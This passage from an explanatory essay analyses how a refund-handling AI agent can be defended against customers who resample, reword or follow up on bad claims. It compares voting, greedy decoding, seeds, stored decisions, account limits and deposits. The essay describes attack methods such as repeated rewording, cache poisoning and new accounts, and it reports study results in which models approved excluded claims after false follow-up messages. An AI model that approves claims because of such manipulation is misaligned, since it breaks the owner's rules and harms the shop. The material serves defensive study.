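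In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and counted a question as settled once one option reached a probability of 95 percent. In the groups of questions they continued training on, 1,792 questions settled, and no other option ever overtook the winner. When two options start out close, luck in the first few votes can decide between them, so a wording that the agent refuses slightly more often than it approves could end up almost certain to be approved. The models chose a single letter without reasoning first, so longer answers may behave differently.

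Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give evidence that wrong majorities often do little harm in large, mixed batches. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 256 problems at a time. Training changes parameters that all the problems share, so a problem's own label accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. The errors on different problems pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while the useful changes added up. On separate test problems, wrong majorities became right about three times as often as they would have from resampling alone. Training on the true answers still gave higher final accuracy.

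The cancellation depends on the mistakes being unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30 percent of the true labels at random, the overall direction of training stayed the same. Reversing the same share by a single rule based on answer length destroyed that direction. They expect majority training to fail where many questions share a misconception, or where the model sees the same questions so often that errors build up. Hwang and colleagues trained repeatedly on one to 64 questions, which may explain why wrong answers took hold there.

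A refund agent's mistakes are likely to be related. If it tends to accept a certain kind of hard-luck story, it will wrongly approve many claims for the same reason, and training on its majority answers would strengthen that tendency. If the shop trains on incoming claims, an attacker might strengthen it deliberately by submitting many versions of a story that already works. When the owner knows that certain claims are bad, the owner can train the agent directly to refuse them instead of relying on the majority.

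## How does voting compare with fixed answers, memory and limits on retries?

Storing an agent's first answer and returning it every time is one way to handle exact repeats of a request with less computation than voting. But the stored answer may be bad, and a customer who changes a few words gets a new one. Voting makes each answer less likely to be bad, so it works best together with a stored decision and a limit on attempts.

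The refund agent's percentages below are calculations. None of the experiments tested a voting agent against repeated tries.

### Decoding without randomness

If the decoder always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), the agent should give the same answer whenever it receives the same request. A customer who resends the same message would gain nothing, and the shop would pay for only one sample. He would have to reword the message until he found a version that the agent always approves.

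The greedy answer can differ from the most common answer, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step without considering which answer it leads to. Suppose the refund agent begins its reasoning on a bad claim with the customer's story in 40 percent of runs, with the return date in 30 percent and with the shop's policy in 30 percent. It approves the claim whenever it begins with the story and refuses otherwise. Each run has a 60 percent chance of refusal, so a majority vote over many runs would result in refusal. Greedy decoding always begins with the story, because that is the most likely opening, and so approves the claim every time.

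Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, but the long text it produces is one that sampling would rarely produce. In an example from *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the most probable word has a probability of 0.45 at every step, so a sampled text matches the greedy one for ten words with probability 0.45^10, or about 1 in 2,900. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025) proves that voting can be far more accurate than greedy decoding for a simplified model that works out the coefficients of an equation from a few examples. With ten coefficients, greedy decoding finds the right ones at most 20 percent of the time, because it tends to loop. A majority vote finds them at least 99.8 percent of the time, given enough reasoning steps.

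When the whole answer is a single token, such as "approve" or "refuse", greedy decoding returns the most probable answer, so one sample gives the same result as a vote over unlimited samples. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) proves that, under a stated condition, greedy decoding is the best strategy for questions about images, where answers are short and concentrated on a few options.

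An agent that answers in one token cannot reason first, which can do more harm than good. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 130 claims that written rules clearly exclude. With a harmless note from the customer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrongly approved 14.4 percent of them without reasoning and 0.3 percent with it. But Seed-2.0-Mini's rate rose with reasoning, from 5.9 to 9.5 percent.

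### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Setting the temperature to zero selects greedy decoding, but the same request can still produce different text. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the variation to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The server's programs add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and that size depends on how busy the server is.

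The company asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. After the company rewrote the server's programs to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten programs took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the originals.

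Rounding differences can change the agent's text even at temperature zero, but the decision often stays the same. Temperature zero therefore probably stops most exact repeats from succeeding, except when the wording leaves the agent almost evenly split between decisions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the variation is especially pronounced in reasoning models, because a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought.

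Server programs now offer deterministic modes, but these are optional and reduce speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one for SGLang, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts its overhead at about 34 percent. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode that is still in beta. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request in deterministic mode could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56 percent, and suggests that this is why developers use such modes mainly for debugging. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy work, and it handled 15 to 324 percent more text per second than a system with rewritten programs.

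Identical requests can also get different outputs because servers store intermediate results for the beginning of a request and reuse them when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this reuse at temperature zero with one request at a time, so that batches could not vary. Repeated runs of 80 tool-use tasks matched in every token when reuse was off. Turning it on changed Qwen2.5-7B's output in 37.4 percent of tasks, and in 82.5 percent when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. On a separate set of mathematics problems, reuse made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in average accuracy. A customer's second try could therefore differ from his first because the server reused results stored during the first.

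Developers who build on Claude Fable 5.2 cannot choose greedy decoding, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave out the temperature setting.

### A random seed fixed by the request

A seed is a number that determines which random numbers a program draws. If the owner computes the seed from the text of each request, an exact repeat gets the same random numbers and should get the same answer. The calculation should include a secret key, because otherwise an attacker with access to the same model could work out in advance which wordings succeed. An agent that votes needs a different seed for each sample, since samples with the same seed would be identical.

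Setting a seed adds no overhead, but it controls only the sampling. Hydari and Iqbal point out that numerical differences between runs need a separate fix. The owner of an agent on vLLM can get repeatable answers, even at temperature 0.7, by combining a seed with the deterministic mode. For hosted OpenAI models, Microsoft's *reproducible output* warns that responses can vary even when the seed and the reported system version are the same.

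A seed also loses its effect when the system changes. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only for the same model weights, hardware and software. An upgrade therefore gives every refused customer another chance at a different answer.

Rewording the request also defeats the seed. The owner could compute the seed from the order number instead of the text, but new wording still changes the token probabilities, so the same random numbers can lead to a different decision.

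### Storing the first decision

A table of past requests and decisions is a more reliable way to give repeated requests the same answer. The agent looks up each incoming request and returns the earlier decision if it finds a match. The lookup takes almost no computing, avoids working out the decision again for repeats, and does not depend on the server's arithmetic. A stored decision stays the same after a model update, and the owner can delete it if it turns out to be wrong.

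However, a bad draw lasts until the owner notices it. At q = 0.1, one wording in ten gets an approval on its only draw, and anyone who submits that wording later gets the same approval. The agent also wrongly refuses 10 percent of honest claims, and those customers can no longer fix the mistake by asking again in the same words.

The customer can evade an exact match and get a new draw by adding a single word. The following figures give the customer's chance of at least one approval in 100 tries. In the last column, q varies between wordings according to the Beta(1,9) model used earlier.

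| Defence | Same wording, q = 0.1 | 100 wordings, all with q = 0.1 | 100 wordings, q varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, nothing stored | 99.997% | 99.997% | 99.997% |
| One sample, stored by wording | 10% | 99.997% | 99.997% |
| One sample, stored by order number | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Eleven votes, nothing stored | 3% | 3% | 70% |
| Eleven votes, stored by wording | 0.03% | 3% | 70% |
| Unlimited votes, stored by wording | 0% | 0% | 18% |
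| Eleven votes, stored by order number | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1.2% |

With one stored draw per wording, a customer who tries 100 wordings fails on all of them with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Eleven votes per wording reduce his chance of success to 3 percent if every wording has q = 0.1. If q varies between wordings, his chance is 70 percent, because some wordings have a q near or above one half. Even with unlimited votes, he has the 18 percent chance calculated earlier.

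Voting once and storing the result corrects the main weakness of each method. The vote makes a permanent mistake much less likely, which protects both honest customers and the shop. Storing the result means the shop pays for eleven samples only once per wording, even if a program resubmits the same claim thousands of times. But at the earlier price of 22.6 cents per vote, a customer who tries 100 wordings still costs the shop about $23.

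Storing each decision under the order number works better than storing it under the claim's wording, because the first vote then settles the claim however the customer rephrases it. He can still test wordings on cheap orders and save the one that works for an expensive order, so the owner should look for approved claims that share unusual wording.

Where requests have no such number, the owner could match them by similarity, but an attacker can then craft a request that the system matches with the wrong stored answer, such as an approval meant for someone else. In attack tests, *LaCache* reduced such false matches to nearly zero by also checking whether the model's responses to the two requests would begin differently. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) tested a defence against planted entries that held the attack's success rate to 0.8 percent or less for three ways of constructing the entries.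 Unlike these attackers, a customer who rewords a refused claim wants to avoid a match.

### Recognising a returning customer

To recognise someone who comes back, the shop needs something harder to change than the wording, such as an account or a payment card. Honest customers lose some privacy, and the shop can mix up people who share an account. An attacker can avoid being recognised by opening new accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) analyses attackers whose accounts a service cannot connect, and notes that every decision also gives them feedback for the next try.

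Ordinary software can count a customer's attempts and return the stored decision without involving the model. If the owner instead shows the model the earlier conversation, the next try is a different request and may have a higher q.

Yao and colleagues tested models in such conversations, giving them written rules, a fact sheet marked as verified and a note from the customer marked as unverified. In each of the 130 bad claims, the fact sheet showed that one required item, such as a receipt, was missing. If the model refused, the customer sent one more message.

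Asking again in the same conversation rarely worked. Across four model families with reasoning on or off, polite requests to reconsider and emotional appeals succeeded at most 1.9 percent of the time. DeepSeek without reasoning approved 14.4 percent of bad claims on the first try. When the customer politely persisted after a refusal, it approved only 0.5 percent of the refused claims. Part of that drop is a selection effect, because the claims a model refuses are the ones it was less likely to approve in the first place.

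A made-up fact, such as a claim to have attached a receipt that did not exist, was much more effective. The table shows how often the models approved when the same false claim came in a fresh request and when it came after a refusal. The last column shows how often they approved when they were also told that everything the customer writes is unverified and that they must decide only on the fact sheet.

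| Model | Fresh request | After a refusal | After a refusal, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 39.2% | 85.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | 19.6% | 36.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 8.6% | 44.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning | 3.0% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, no reasoning | 36.2% | 80.3% | 58.7% |
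| Seed-2.0-Mini, reasoning | 46.7% | 95.3% | 40.7% |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable model in the study, approved none of the bad claims under any condition the researchers ran.

The follow-up did not depend on the earlier refusal to be persuasive. When the researchers replaced the refusal with a neutral reply or a promise to consider more information, the separate message still usually succeeded more often than the same claim in a fresh request. Mentioning the refusal in a fresh request and asking for reconsideration raised the success rate by at most 3 percentage points, except with Seed. One explanation is that models treat a later message as newer than the records. When the researchers added a line saying the records had been rechecked and had not changed, only Seed with reasoning still approved a separate message significantly more often than the same claim merged into the request.

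The instruction led models to reject some valid claims and did not stop all the bad ones. When the fact sheet now confirmed a claim's missing item, Haiku without reasoning approved 86.2 percent of claims without the instruction and 76.7 percent with it. If an earlier reply had promised to consider more information, DeepSeek without reasoning still approved 45.3 percent of the bad claims despite the instruction.

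These experiments tested attack messages prepared in advance, not an attacker who searches freely. Where DeepSeek with reasoning and the two Haiku versions still refused, sending them a third and fourth message produced one approval in 782 calls.

As with altered copies, the effect of voting on these messages would depend on how the successes are spread across claims, which the published averages do not show. For Haiku with reasoning, eleven votes would cut the 22.4 percent to about 2 percent if every claim had that q. For Seed with reasoning, approval was clearly the most likely answer to most of the claims, so voting would make approval of those claims even more likely.

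Yao and colleagues recommend adding new evidence to the fact sheet only after the company has verified it. For the refund agent, this suggests reopening a stored decision when the verified record changes, and otherwise returning the same decision whatever the customer writes. An honest customer who finds a receipt would then get a new vote once the company verifies it, but merely mentioning a receipt would not trigger one.

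Decisions on other customers' claims can also influence a model. Yao and colleagues cite a finding that changing the recorded outcomes of similar past cases from refusal to approval made a model more likely to approve an unchanged request. One bad approval could therefore raise q for many later claims. To test for the influence of past cases, *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) uses requests that a model approves between 25 and 75 percent of the time, where a small influence should have the most effect. Such requests are hard to identify from a few runs. Of 65 that fell in this range over four runs, only 24 stayed in it over another 34 runs.

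### Limits and fees

A limit on attempts caps m in the resampler's formula. If the agent takes one sample per attempt and q = 0.1, the customer has a 10 percent chance on the first attempt, so no limit can reduce the chance to 1 percent. With eleven votes per attempt, the shop could allow 33 attempts and keep the chance within 1 percent, so honest customers would rarely notice the limit.

The customer can evade the limit by opening new accounts. If each account allows three attempts, he needs an average of 3.7 accounts when the agent decides from a single sample and about 1,130 when it takes a majority vote over eleven. If each account costs him $1 to open, he would spend about $3.70 on average to get a $50 refund without the vote and about $1,130 with it, so the vote makes the refund not worth pursuing.

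That advantage shrinks if he rewords the claim each time. Under the Beta(1,9) model, he needs only 28 accounts on average when the agent takes eleven votes, so he still makes a profit. If the shop allows one attempt per account, he needs 84 accounts and loses money. A strict limit harms honest customers less when the agent votes, because the vote rarely refuses a good claim by chance.

A fee for every attempt charges honest customers for requesting refunds they are owed. A deposit that the shop keeps only after a refusal mainly charges people with bad claims. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, a customer who keeps trying until he succeeds gets (1 − q)/q refusals on average, which is nine at q = 0.1. The deposit must therefore exceed $5.56 to make pursuing a $50 refund unprofitable on average. With a deposit of that size, an honest customer whose claim fails 10 percent of the time,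 and who keeps trying, would lose 62 cents on average.

With eleven votes, a deposit of about 60 cents is enough even against a customer who rewords the claim each time, and honest customers lose almost nothing. The deposit must rise in proportion to the payout, so a $5,000 payout would require about $60, which might put off people with valid claims. Deposits also give the shop a reason to leave mistaken refusals uncorrected, since it earns money from each one.
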